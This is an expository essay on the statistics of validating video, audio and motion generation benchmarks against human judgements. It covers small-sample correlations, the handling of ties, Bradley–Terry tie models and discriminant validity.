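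| Models | r needed for p = 0.05 | Chance of matching the human order at random | 95% interval for r = 0.9488 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 | 1 in 6 | undefined |
| 4 | 0.950 | 1 in 24 | −0.14 to 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.878 | 1 in 120 | 0.41 to 0.997 |
| 10 | 0.632 | 1 in 3.6 million | 0.79 to 0.99 |
| 15 | 0.514 | 1 in 1.3 trillion | 0.85 to 0.98 |

AVBench had already scored a fifth model. Adding it to the correlation would have lowered the p-value for audio-text consistency from 0.051 to 0.014, if the coefficient had stayed the same.

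A correlation over three models is much weaker evidence than one over four. *VABench* (2025), an earlier benchmark for video with sound, had six professional evaluators rate videos from three models, turned the ratings into win ratios and reported strong Pearson correlations. With n = 3, the exponent in Student's formula is negative, so even unrelated scores most often give coefficients near −1 or 1. About 29% of the time, the coefficient is above 0.9 or below −0.9.

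A small study can also make a good metric look worse than it is. Under the same normal assumption, a metric whose true correlation with human judgments is 0.9 would exceed 0.95 in only about 44% of four-model studies. A mediocre metric with a true correlation of 0.5 would exceed it in about 9%. A result above 0.95 is therefore about five times as likely from the good metric as from the mediocre one, which is some evidence of a good metric but weak support for a leaderboard. By comparison, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), which tested metrics for explanations of AI decisions, calculated that 25 to 30 data points gave it an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 or more.

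### Why more votes do not replace more models

VBench collected about 3,000 comparisons for a typical dimension, but each correlation has a sample size of four, with one point per model. The comparisons only determine where each point lies, so collecting more would make the positions more precise without adding any points.

Collecting more human votes is enough if the coefficient only needs to show how well the metric matched people on Sora 2, Veo 3 Fast, Wan 2.6 and Kling 2.6. But benchmarks are meant to score models that people haven't judged, and four models are a small sample for that purpose.

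In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) measured how much this matters for summarisation systems. They took three collections of human-rated summaries and split both the systems and the source documents in half. They used one half to calculate a 95% interval for a metric's correlation with human ratings, then checked whether the correlation in the other half fell inside it. They built some intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the data with repeats allowed and recalculating the correlation each time.

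Resampling only the documents, with the systems fixed, gave 95% intervals that contained the new correlation just 58% to 70% of the time. Resampling both documents and systems raised this to between 82% and 98%. Intervals from Fisher's formula contained it 72% to 87% of the time, so the intervals for AVBench may be too narrow even though they are already wide.

Bootstrapping can't make up for having only four models either. About a third of the resamples would contain only two different models, and two points always lie on a straight line, so r would be exactly −1 or 1 in those resamples.

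More votes do reduce the other part of the uncertainty. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that noise in human labels keeps even a perfect metric below a correlation of 1, and that repeating the same study could give a different figure. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found that annotating more summaries narrowed the intervals considerably. Even with 12 models, a correlation can be imprecise if there are too few cases. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes at companies, compared 12 models' ranking on the benchmark with their ranking on real changes. Spearman's coefficient was 0.92, but resampling the real changes gave an interval of 0.50 to 0.92, and leaving out two changes at US banks lowered the coefficient to 0.73.

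A study with a limited budget should therefore spread its votes over more models. *StreamAV-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for streaming video with sound, did this. For each of its 17 metrics, three annotators judged 120 pairs of outputs from 13 systems, with ties allowed. This gave 360 votes per metric, about an eighth of VBench's usual number. Its Spearman coefficients range from 0.77 to 0.94, lower than AVBench's best results. With 13 systems, however, even a coefficient of 0.77 has a p-value of about 0.002, compared with 0.20 for AVBench's coefficient of 0.80 on audio quality.

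*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when comparing benchmarks, and used 15. It gives a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation over 15 models when the true correlation is near zero. The formula for this error, 1/√(n − 1), gives 0.58 for four models.

In a balanced design the win ratios always average 0.5, so any three of them determine the fourth. Student's result still applies with four models rather than three, because Pearson's formula subtracts the average from each list anyway, and the result already accounts for the free value this removes.

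### The fifth model

AVBench's own scores show how much one model can change a correlation. NISQA measures only the sound and the video aesthetics metric measures only the picture, so there is no obvious reason for them to agree. But over the four models in the human study, their mean scores on the normal prompts have a Pearson correlation of 0.93. Kling 2.6 happens to be the best of the four on both metrics, and Sora 2 the worst. Adding the fifth model, Seedance 1.5 Pro, lowers the correlation to 0.60 because it has the best audio quality of the five but ranks fourth for video aesthetics.

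Changing the prompts can matter as much. On the normal prompts, lip synchronisation and speech content have a correlation of −0.998 over the four models, which suggests a near-perfect trade-off between them. On the hard prompts the correlation is −0.74. The −0.998 is the most extreme correlation among the 45 pairs of AVBench's ten dimensions, and chance alone would be expected to produce one of about 0.98 in size among that many pairs. Neither example involves human judgements, but the arithmetic is the same when one of the two lists of numbers comes from people.

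Seedance 1.5 Pro is also the model for which a human check would have been most useful. On both the normal and the hard prompts, AVBench ranks it first of the five models for audio quality and audio aesthetics, and last for audio-video consistency. Nobody in the study judged its sound or synchronisation to check these rankings. Audio quality also has the lowest of the six correlation coefficients in the text.

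Many other models are in the same position. *T2AV-Compass*, another benchmark for video with sound, scored 15 systems. Confidence intervals are calculated as if the models in a study were a random sample of the models people will later want to score, but developers usually pick well-known models that are available at the time. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that a correlation of this kind depends on which inputs and even which systems were used to calculate it. If next year's models fail in new ways, the true uncertainty is larger than any of these intervals.

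### Three replies

One could argue that the two-sided test is too strict, because Yang and colleagues built their evaluators to agree with people and so had good reason to expect a positive correlation. A one-sided test, which counts only positive correlations, halves the p-values. Audio-text consistency then passes at 0.026, as do four of the six dimensions, and 11 of VBench's 16 dimensions pass instead of seven.

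This is fair, but it only makes it easier to show that a metric is better than nothing. Users need to know whether the metric agrees closely with human win ratios, and even a one-sided 95% bound for audio-text consistency allows a true correlation as low as 0.17.

The number of dimensions is a better argument for the metrics. All six coefficients in the text are high, and if the dimensions were independent, six useless metrics would do this well together only about once in 30,000 tries. One generally superior model can't explain the agreement either, because Sora 2 has the highest mean score of the four models in four dimensions on the normal prompts and the lowest in four others. The metrics' scores seem to match people's judgments of where each model is strong or weak, which would be unlikely if most of the metrics were useless.

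The dimensions aren't independent, though. Audio-video and video-text consistency rank the four models in the same order, and their mean scores correlate at 0.93. A peculiarity of one model, such as Sora 2's natural voices and poor audio quality, can affect several coefficients at once. More importantly, measuring a tenth dimension on the same four models adds no evidence about how the metrics would score a fifth model. The agreement across dimensions makes it likely that AVBench as a whole tracks human judgement for these models, but it can't show that each metric does, or that the result holds for other models.

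The third reply is that Yang and colleagues also tested their evaluators without using the four models. On deliberately mismatched material, the trained evaluators were right in 84% of audio-text cases, 91% of video-text cases and 98% of audio-video cases. These tests do not depend on the small sample of models, and they are probably better evidence than the correlations for the three consistency dimensions.

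The constructed mismatches are of the same general kind as those in the training data, and a video model may make mistakes they don't cover. The 84% may also be less impressive than it looks. Qwen2-Audio, which tends to answer "yes", scored only 25% on the same test, which suggests that about three quarters of the cases are mismatches. Always answering "no" would then score about 75%. The other seven dimensions have no such test.

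Yang and colleagues also checked their metrics against the experts' individual choices. Excluding ties, the metric scored the experts' preferred video higher in 85.4% of comparisons, averaged over seven dimensions, and in 98.1% for speech content. For video-text consistency, the trained evaluator reached 92.3%, compared with 47.4% for the same model before training. This rules out the possibility that the metric and the experts produced similar win ratios while favoring different videos. A study that reports only win ratios cannot rule this out.

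But these comparisons cover only six pairings, since they all come from the same four models. If experts nearly always prefer Wan 2.6's speech to Kling 2.6's, a metric can get those comparisons right just by distinguishing the two models. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) found this effect in a much larger dataset. Over about 56,000 outputs from ten translation systems, four metrics had correlations of 0.30 to 0.53 with communicative success, but within the outputs of each of the two strongest systems, the correlations were close to zero. The metrics could distinguish weak systems from strong ones but not a strong system's good translations from its bad ones. AVBench could check for the same problem by reporting its accuracy separately for each pairing, especially those in which the experts' votes were close to even.

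## MBench: how ties change the result

In October 2025, *The Quest for Generalizable Motion Generation* introduced MBench, a benchmark for models that turn a text description into the movements of a 3D human figure. Its human study closely follows VBench's, and VBench's first author, Ziqi Huang, was one of MBench's developers. Like VBench and AVBench, MBench lets people declare a tie and gives each model half a point for it. Its developers also reported how ties and contested labels affected their results.

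MBench has 450 prompts and nine dimensions. Motion-condition consistency measures whether the figure does what the prompt describes, and motion generalizability measures the same thing for unusual actions, such as trampling over flowerbeds with heavy steps. The other seven dimensions concern physical quality, for instance whether the body jitters, the feet slide or float, or one part of the body passes through another.

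Annotators watched rendered videos from five models. These form ten pairs, so N prompts give 10N comparisons, and each model takes part in 4N. For consistency and generalizability, annotators saw two videos side by side and chose the one that better fitted the prompt. For physical quality, they rated each video on its own from 0 to 2, and each video came up five times in random order. The developers then calculated human win ratios. The paper does not explain how they turned ratings into wins, but presumably the higher-rated video won.

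A three-point scale produces many ties. If annotators used the three ratings equally often and at random, a third of comparisons between two ratings would be ties. If they gave 80% of videos the same rating and split the rest evenly between the other two, the tie rate would be 66%. Averaging each video's five ratings would reduce the tie rate.

### The algebra of half credit

Let n be the total number of comparisons. Since T = n − W − L, the win ratio simplifies to

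0.5 + (W − L)/(2n).

Only the difference between wins and losses affects the score. A model with 60 wins, no ties and 40 losses gets 0.60, and so does a model with 25 wins, 70 ties and 5 losses. Yet when people had a preference, they favoured the second model by five to one and the first by only three to two. Other ways of counting ties give the two models different scores, but which model scores higher depends on the method.

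| Treatment of ties | 60 wins, 0 ties, 40 losses | 25 wins, 70 ties, 5 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point for each side | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Drop them | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Count a win for both sides | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Credit only outright wins | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The effect on a correlation is easier to see after separating the tie rate t from q, the share of its decisive comparisons that a model won:

win ratio = 0.5 + (1 − t)(q − 0.5).

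Suppose every model ties half the time. A model that wins 80% of its decisive comparisons then gets 0.65 instead of 0.80, and one that wins 40% gets 0.45 instead of 0.40. Every distance from 0.5 shrinks by half. This rescaling doesn't change Pearson's coefficient or the ranks, so all three coefficients are the same as if the study had dropped the ties.

Unequal tie rates can change which model ranks higher. If the second model in the table had 24 wins and 71 ties, its win ratio would be 0.595, just below the first model's. Excluding ties, the second model would still be far ahead, at 0.83 to the first model's 0.60.

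Tie rates normally differ somewhat between models, because a model in the middle of the pool has close rivals on both sides. In the earlier example with four models and sixty comparisons, the middle models, B and C, tied 30% and 27% of the time, while A and D tied 20% and 17%. These differences hardly matter there, since dropping the ties from the human judgements raises Pearson's coefficient only from 0.918 to 0.925. Giving half credit for ties becomes a problem when one model ties far more often than the rest, which readers can't detect unless the paper reports tie rates.

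### A metric that can only pass or fail

To measure consistency and generalizability, MBench uses a vision-language model, which describes the movement in a video and then chooses the best match from ten descriptions. One is correct, and the nine decoys range from nearly unrelated to very similar. The video scores 1 if the choice is correct and 0 otherwise, so two generative models tie when their videos get the same score. The developers note that these ties reduce the variation in the metric win ratios.

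The algebra gives the size of the reduction. Prompts on which two models get the same result add nothing to W − L, so the difference between wins and losses depends only on the two pass rates. In a pool of five models, a model with pass rate p has

metric win ratio = 0.5 + (5/8)(p − p̄),

where p̄ is the average pass rate of the five. MBench's published pass rates for nine models run from 0.37 to 0.53 for consistency and from 0.38 to 0.68 for generalizability. The metric win ratios of any five of these models therefore span at most 0.10 for consistency and 0.19 for generalizability.

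This narrow range does not by itself lower the correlation, since it is only another rescaling. Pass/fail scores even have an advantage over VBench's continuous metrics, because the metric win ratio is a linear function of the pass rate. Both therefore rank the models identically and have the same Pearson correlation with the human win ratios. Validating the win ratios also validates the mean scores, as long as both come from the same videos.

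The narrow range makes chance errors more important. With one video for each of 100 prompts, the difference between two models' pass rates has a standard error of about seven percentage points if their successes are independent, and somewhat less if they tend to pass on the same prompts. The three lowest pass rates for consistency are 0.37, 0.38 and 0.39. The order of these three models could easily be different on another 100 prompts, and the Spearman's coefficient that MBench reports depends only on the order. With five models, each swap of neighbours lowers it by 0.1.

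A pass-or-fail metric also discards differences that people can see. If one model produces a clumsy attempt at body surfing and another produces a figure standing still, the metric may fail both, while an annotator would prefer the first. Scoring each output by the probability that the vision-language model assigns to the correct description would break most of these ties. AVBench's trained evaluators do this with the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

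### Feet that float

Foot floating has a lower correlation than MBench's other dimensions. The developers explain that people are not very sensitive to slight floating, so the human win ratios cluster around 0.5, whereas their physics-based metric "can precisely distinguish these differences".

Clustering around 0.5 lowers the correlation if the real differences between models become small relative to chance errors. Shrinking all the distances equally would not change it. Suppose each model takes part in 600 comparisons, from 150 prompts and four opponents, and people see no difference in 80% of them. Even if all 600 were independent, a model's win ratio would have a standard error of about 0.009. If the true human win ratios had a standard deviation of 0.01 across models, even a perfect metric would reach a correlation of only about 0.74. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it would reach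 0.98.

So the developers may be right that the metric detects what people miss. Floating is a real fault. *T2MBench* (2026), another motion benchmark, lists it with foot sliding and ground penetration among the failures a model can produce while scoring well on statistical metrics.

But a metric that measured something irrelevant would produce the same result. If it mistook deliberate jumps for floating, or put the floor at slightly the wrong height for one model, it would also find clear differences where people saw none. The human win ratios would still cluster around 0.5 and the correlation would still be low. The developers take high correlations as a sign that their metrics are reliable but attribute the low one to the limits of human perception, and by that reasoning no correlation could count against a metric.

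The developers could use the existing labels to help settle the question by sorting the comparisons by the gap between the two videos' metric scores. If the metric measures floating and people only miss the subtle cases, then as the gap grows, ties should become less common and people should increasingly prefer the video that the metric prefers. If the metric measures something irrelevant, people who do pick a video should agree with the metric about half the time, however large the gap is. Some gaps are large. MotionCraft's published floating score is 0.402, about three times MotionDiffuse's 0.126, where lower is better. People might not notice a slight float, but they should notice some of what causes a threefold difference.

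A more direct test would be to raise the figure in recorded human movement off the ground by known amounts and check whether the metric's score rises with the height. Showing the same clips to annotators would reveal how high the feet must be before people notice. This matters for how developers use the metric, since a float nobody can see may be harmless in an animation but not in movements a robot has to copy.

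### Revised labels

MBench's annotators also rated each video individually in the dimensions that used direct comparison. When the ratings clearly favoured one video but the annotator had chosen the other, the developers changed the comparison result to match the ratings. They did this to reduce bias in the pairwise labels.

The revision does not use the metric's scores, so it does not directly push the human results towards the metric. If most of the contradictions were slips, such as clicking the wrong side, the revision made the human win ratios more accurate. But it assumes that ratings are more trustworthy than comparisons, and Shah and colleagues found the opposite in all seven of their tasks. An annotator who rates two videos separately may see which is better only when they appear together.

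Each revision turns a loss into a win, which raises a model's score by a full point, twice as much as changing a loss to a tie. With 100 prompts, each model is in 400 comparisons, so 20 revisions in its favour would raise its win ratio by 0.05, half the largest possible range of the metric win ratios for consistency. The paper does not report how many labels changed or what counted as a clear difference. Reporting the correlation with and without the revisions would show whether they mattered. Counting contradictory pairs as ties would have been more cautious.

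### Dropping ties or forbidding them

Dropping ties shows clearly which model people prefer when they have a preference, but it can give a model a high win ratio based on very few remaining comparisons. A model with 5 wins, 94 ties and 1 loss would get 0.83, the same as the model with 25 wins and 5 losses. Dropping ties also unbalances the design. If a strong model ties mostly with other strong models, removing those ties leaves it with a larger share of easy opponents.

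The alternative is to forbid ties, as *T2AV-Compass* did in December 2025 in a human study of video with sound. Five annotators compared videos from five systems on 50 prompts and had to choose a winner for both instruction following and realism. For each prompt, they judged four randomly chosen pairs of systems. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices, and the resulting order of systems was identical to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model they used as a metric.

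A random order of the five systems would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching the human one, so the match is reasonable evidence that Gemini can separate these systems, although they were easy to separate. The table gives the head-to-head results for neighbours in the human ranking.

| Pair | Share of choices for the higher-ranked system |
|---|---|
| Veo-3.1 and Wan-2.6 | 76.5% |
| Wan-2.6 and PixVerse-V5.5 | 77.3% |
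| PixVerse-V5.5 and Ovi-1.1 | 69.0% |
| Ovi-1.1 and JavisDiT | 94.4% |

Even the closest pair in the human comparison split 69 to 31. The comparison did not include Sora-2, which trails Veo-3.1 by less than half a point out of 100 on the benchmark's full leaderboard.

The forced choice also hides how sure people were. A 69–31 split could mean that annotators had a clear preference every time and chose PixVerse-V5.5 in 69% of comparisons, or that they clearly preferred it in 38% and guessed evenly in the other 62%. With a tie option, the first case would have produced no ties and the second 62% ties.

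The researchers converted the strengths to the Elo scale by multiplying by 400, which is the wrong factor. They wrote that a 400-point gap means a 90.9% chance of winning, but on their scale it is one unit of strength, so the chance is e/(1 + e), or 73%. Veo-3.1 leads Wan-2.6 by about 405 points and won 76.5% of the comparisons between the two, which is much closer to 73% than to 90.9%. On the standard Elo scale, the gap between the best and worst systems would be about 1,040 points instead of 2,398, but the order of the systems would be the same.

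If people had to choose a winner for foot floating and guessed at random instead of declaring ties, chance errors would more than double at a tie rate of 80%. Forcing a choice would help only if the guesses favoured the better model often enough to outweigh the added error. For a pair of models where people see no difference in 80% of comparisons and choose the better model in 60% of the rest, the guesses would have to favour the better model more than about 53% of the time.

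### Bradley–Terry and its extensions

A statistical model can keep ties as a third outcome instead of converting them. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which Chatbot Arena uses for its rankings. If π stands for e^s, where s is an item's strength, its formula is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ).

The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for ties, because the chances of winning and losing add up to 1. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, describe how Chatbot Arena handled ties by counting half of each pair's ties as wins for each side. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that this violates the model's statistical assumptions but can work well for estimating strengths rather than probabilities.

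Rao and Kupper proposed an extension in 1967. They reasoned that some judges' perception is not sharp enough to detect a small difference, and that such a judge declares a tie whenever the difference falls below a threshold. This is essentially the MBench developers' account of foot floating. With a tie parameter ν of at least 1, the probabilities are

P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + νπⱼ),

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)πᵢπⱼ/[(πᵢ + νπⱼ)(νπᵢ + πⱼ)].

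If ν is 1, ties disappear and the Bradley–Terry model returns.

Davidson's extension of 1970 starts from a different principle. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain that Davidson wanted the odds between winning and losing to depend only on the two strengths, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model. Rao and Kupper's version breaks that rule. Davidson made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the strengths:

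P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ)),

P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ)/(πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ)).

Here ν can be any number from zero up, and zero means no ties. Leaving out the ties gives back the Bradley–Terry probabilities exactly.

In both extensions, ties are most common between equally strong models, which tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1) under Rao and Kupper and ν/(ν + 2) under Davidson. Such models tie half the time when ν is 3 under Rao and Kupper or 2 under Davidson. With these values, ties become rarer faster under Rao and Kupper as the gap in strength grows. At a gap of two units, where the stronger model would win 88% of comparisons in the Bradley–Terry model, the tie rate is 25% under Rao and Kupper and 39% under Davidson.

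Davidson's model also gives a reason to award half credit for a tie. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) explains that in a balanced design, the model ranks items exactly as counting two points for a win and one for a tie would, whatever the value of ν. The win ratios give the same order, so applying Davidson's model to MBench's balanced comparisons would leave every Spearman coefficient unchanged. Pearson's coefficient could change, because the estimated strengths are spaced differently from the win ratios.

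This justification depends on one tie parameter being enough for all pairs. If the two models with a win ratio of 0.60 had both played the same opponent, Davidson's model would give them equal strengths and the same probability of a tie, although one tied in 70% of comparisons and the other never did. The assumption can also fit real data poorly. Ameli and colleagues fitted both extensions to about 1.4 million Chatbot Arena votes, of which 20.4% were ties, and found errors above 10% in the predicted ties. They reduced the errors a hundredfold by letting the tie parameter vary between pairs. The rankings were still highly correlated across the 30 versions they tried, and the top chatbots' ranks were more stable than those of the lower ones.

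*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) found that Davidson's model fitted its data worse than simple rules such as splitting or dropping the ties, and called this unexpected. A study that only needs to rank a few models in a balanced design gains little from more complicated statistical models. These are more useful when the design is unbalanced, as in *T2AV-Compass*, or when researchers want to predict how often two models will tie.

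### What a tie means

All of these methods except dropping ties treat a tie as evidence that two models are close. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on about 160,000 votes from three Chatbot Arena collections, covering text, search and images. Ties made up between 30% and 40% of each collection.

The researchers went through the votes in chronological order and predicted each result, including ties, from the models' current ratings. They did this twice with each of four rating systems, once updating the ratings after every vote and once ignoring ties in the updates. Ignoring ties improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of rating system and vote collection, by an average of 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms depending on the system. If ties showed that two models were close, ignoring them should have made the predictions worse.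 Leaving out the same number of votes at random did not help, so the improvement did not come simply from using less data.

Tang and colleagues then looked at which votes ended in ties. They had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 user questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely than usual for the easiest questions and 35% more likely for the most objective ones, probably because both chatbots gave the same correct answer. Ties were only 4% to 11% less likely than usual among the tenth of votes with the largest gaps between the two chatbots' ratings, although Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's both predict that ties become rarer as the gap grows.

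The gains in accuracy are small. For example, the Elo system's accuracy on the search votes rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. The test also used ratings that change after each vote, where a tie immediately pulls the two ratings together, so it doesn't prove that ties are useless in a study that counts all its votes at once. A language model, not the users, judged which questions were easy.

If the finding carries over to benchmarks, it makes half credit for ties safer in a balanced design, where every pair of models faces the same prompts. Ties that come from easy prompts then affect all models about equally and only rescale the win ratios. The risk is greater when ties come from particular pairs, such as two models that share an architecture and make nearly identical videos. MBench's developers could distinguish these two sources by tabulating their human ties separately by prompt and by model pair.

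## HumanScore: whether a high correlation shows that the right thing is measured

VBench, AVBench and MBench each compared four or five models, so chance could explain some of their high correlations. *HumanScore* (Xiang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen. It scores human movement in generated video and reports Spearman coefficients "close to 1.0" in every dimension. With thirteen models, a coefficient of 0.95 has a 95% interval of 0.84 to 0.99, so chance is unlikely to explain these correlations. But a metric can rank models as people do and still measure something other than what its name suggests.

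### Six measurements of a moving body

The benchmark covers 51 movements, from walking to high kicks, each in a gentle and an intense version, for a total of 102 prompts. Every prompt specifies one person, fully visible, in front of a static camera. Each model made one video per prompt. Six metrics, in three tiers, are then used to check the videos for things a real body cannot do.

| Tier | Metric | What lowers the score |
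|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Extra limbs | A detector finds an additional hand, arm, leg or foot |
| Anatomy | Bone length | A bone changes length during the video |
| Kinematics | Joint range of motion | A joint bends more than 15 degrees past its anatomical limit |
| Kinematics | Self-collision | One part of the body passes through another |
| Kinetics | Kinematic extremes | A joint or limb moves faster than a person could move it |
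| Kinetics | Motion smoothness | A joint accelerates too sharply |

Kinetics normally deals with forces, but nobody can reliably infer forces from a single camera's video, so this tier uses speeds and accelerations instead.

Four of the six metrics depend on a fitted skeleton. A pose estimator, a model that locates the body in an image, finds 87 landmarks in each frame. An optimiser then fits a biomechanical skeleton to them, with joints that move as human joints do, so that the knee, for example, only hinges. For joint range of motion, the score is

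100 × (1 − 0.5 × frequency − 0.3 × severity − 0.2 × persistence),

where frequency is the share of frames with a violation, severity is how bad those frames are on average, from 0 to 1, and persistence is the longest unbroken run of bad frames as a share of the video. If a knee bends too far in 20 of 100 frames, with an average severity of 0.4 and a longest run of ten frames, the video scores 76. Most of the other metrics use the same formula or a close variant.

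### Twelve hundred responses

Xiang and colleagues collected about 1,200 responses from researchers in AI and biomechanics. The surveys showed random pairs of videos that different models made from the same prompt. As in VBench, a tie gave each model half a point.

Each response compares two models, so each of the thirteen models appeared in about 185 responses. If the responses were divided evenly among the three tiers, each model had about 62 comparisons per tier; if they were divided evenly among the six metrics, it had about 31 per metric. The paper does not specify how the responses were divided, or whether one response could cover several tiers or metrics. VBench had 1,500 comparisons per model in a typical dimension.

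With so few comparisons, coefficients close to 1 are a little surprising. If the true human win ratios of the thirteen models were evenly spaced from 0.2 to 0.8, neighbours would be 0.05 apart, while a win ratio based on 62 comparisons without ties has a standard error of about 0.06. Even a perfect metric would then reach a correlation of only about 0.95 on average, or 0.91 with 31 comparisons. The models may have been further apart, or ties may have reduced the error. Random pairing may also have given some models easier opponents, which would raise their win ratios on both lists.

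Readers cannot tell from the study how noisy the answers were. Thirteen models and 102 prompts make 7,956 possible pairs of videos, so random pairing would seldom show the same pair twice, and Xiang and colleagues do not report agreement between annotators. They acknowledge in their checklist that the paper also omits the participants' instructions and the full annotation protocol.

### When better models are better at everything

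Training a larger model on more data usually produces sharper pictures, steadier subjects and more believable movement. If these qualities improve together across the model pool, a metric for one will correlate with human choices about another. A metric that measured only sharpness could then appear to detect impossible joint angles.

If general quality correlates at 0.95 with both the metric's scores and the human win ratios for some dimension, and the scores and win ratios have nothing else in common, they will still correlate at 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Evaluating more models would make the estimate of this correlation more precise but would not lower the correlation itself.

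Xiang and colleagues calculated Spearman coefficients between HumanScore's tiers and three VBench metrics that mostly concern appearance.

| HumanScore tier | Imaging quality | Aesthetic quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 0.669 | 0.679 | 0.808 |
| Kinematics | 0.927 | 0.898 | 0.962 |
| Kinetics | 0.349 | 0.328 | 0.186 |

The kinematic tier is meant to detect joints that bend too far and limbs that pass through the body. But it ranks models almost exactly as VBench does with its subject consistency metric, which only compares image features between frames.

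These correlations limit what the human study can show. If list A correlates with list B at r, and B with C at s, then the correlation between A and C must lie between

rs − √[(1 − r²)(1 − s²)] and rs + √[(1 − r²)(1 − s²)].

The rule holds for Pearson's coefficient and, applied to ranks, for Spearman's. Suppose "close to 1.0" means 0.98 for kinematics. If both figures were computed from the same models and scores, the correlation with human judgements of kinematics must be at least 0.89 for VBench's subject consistency and 0.79 for its aesthetic quality. A developer could have presented either as a validated metric of joint movement.

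Part of the overlap may be legitimate. A body whose limbs bend the wrong way often changes its appearance too, which lowers subject consistency. That explanation works less well for imaging quality, which measures faults such as blur and noise. The pose estimator is a likelier link there. Xiang and colleagues note that when visual quality is low, even the best methods cannot fit a plausible body, and their metrics then give a low score. A blurred video of a normal squat could therefore score poorly even though the body moves correctly.

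The kinetic tier looks much better, since it correlates only weakly with the appearance metrics. Xiang and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that appearance metrics miss part of what makes movement plausible. The low correlation is not enough by itself, because random numbers would also correlate weakly with those metrics, but it would be good evidence if the kinetic tier also correlated highly with human judgements of kinetics.

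However, the table does not fit the leaderboard that Xiang and colleagues published with it in April 2026. If subject consistency correlates at 0.962 with kinematics and 0.186 with kinetics, the correlation between kinematics and kinetics can be at most 0.45 by the rule above. Across the leaderboard's thirteen models, the correlation between those two tiers is 0.86 (Spearman) or 0.70 (Pearson), so the VBench comparison must rest on other models or other scores. On the leaderboard, models with good kinematics nearly always have good kinetics too. Anatomy is less closely related to either tier, with Spearman coefficients of 0.42 with kinematics and 0.22 with kinetics.

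### Appearance and physics in WorldModelBench

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar separation between appearance and physics in *WorldModelBench*. Their benchmark tests whether video models can simulate the world for uses such as robotics and driving. People marked each video on how well it followed the instruction, the quality of its frames, its continuity over time, and whether it obeyed five physical laws. A video might lose a mark because an object floated or passed through another. Some videos received more than one vote, so Li and colleagues could calculate how often voters agreed, a figure that HumanScore lacks. When they converted the votes into pairwise results, two votes matched 70% of the time.

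Li and colleagues also scored the videos of eight models with VBench. For each pair of models, they calculated a win rate under each benchmark, meaning the share of prompts on which the first model's video scored higher. The two benchmarks' win rates for frame quality had a correlation of 0.69. The correlation was only 0.28 between VBench's overall scores and the physics scores. Across six VBench dimensions, the correlation with physics ranged from −0.05 for dynamic degree to 0.41 for aesthetic quality. They conclude that VBench does not effectively distinguish videos by whether they obey physical laws.

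These correlations are calculated across pairs of models, not individual models. Eight models form 28 pairs and each model is in seven of them, so one unusual model moves seven points. In a standard test, a correlation of 0.69 would be overwhelming evidence if the 28 points were independent, but with eight points its p-value would be about 0.06. The order within each pair matters too, because swapping the two models moves the point. Ties count as no win, so two models that usually tie both get low win rates against each other.

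The benchmark's human ratings also make the low physics figure harder to interpret. Across the 14 models that people rated, the total of the five physics marks has a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the mark for frame quality. A metric that reproduced people's frame-quality ratings exactly, without measuring physics, would therefore correlate with their physics ratings at 0.93. Li and colleagues point out an exception. Luma has much better frames than the open version of Mochi, 0.81 against 0.63, but almost the same physics total.

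VBench may therefore be a poor guide to these physics scores, but a correlation of 0.28 does not show that good appearance and good physics are unrelated across models. The physics totals range only from 3.61 to 4.65 out of 5, so chance errors could explain some of the drop.

### Every metric against every judgement

Psychologists had the same problem with tests of personality and ability. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a new measure needs evidence of both convergent and discriminant validity. A measure has convergent validity if it correlates with other methods of measuring the same trait, and discriminant validity if it does not correlate too highly with measures of traits that are supposed to be different.

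Their classic example is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with the corresponding parts of a test of mental alertness at 0.31 to 0.48. The test was measuring something, but Thorndike's data gave no reason to call it social intelligence.

Benchmarks usually report the correlation between each metric and human judgements of the same dimension, which is evidence of convergent validity. Showing discriminant validity also requires the correlations between each metric and human judgements of the other dimensions. For HumanScore's tiers, the full table might look like this, with invented numbers.

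| Metric | Human judgements of anatomy | Human judgements of kinematics | Human judgements of kinetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Kinematics | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Kinetics | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Each metric correlates very strongly with human judgements of the quality it is named after, but the full table supports only the anatomy metric's name. That metric matches judgements of anatomy far better than it matches any others, while the kinematic and kinetic metrics are interchangeable. Reporting only the diagonal of the table would hide this difference.

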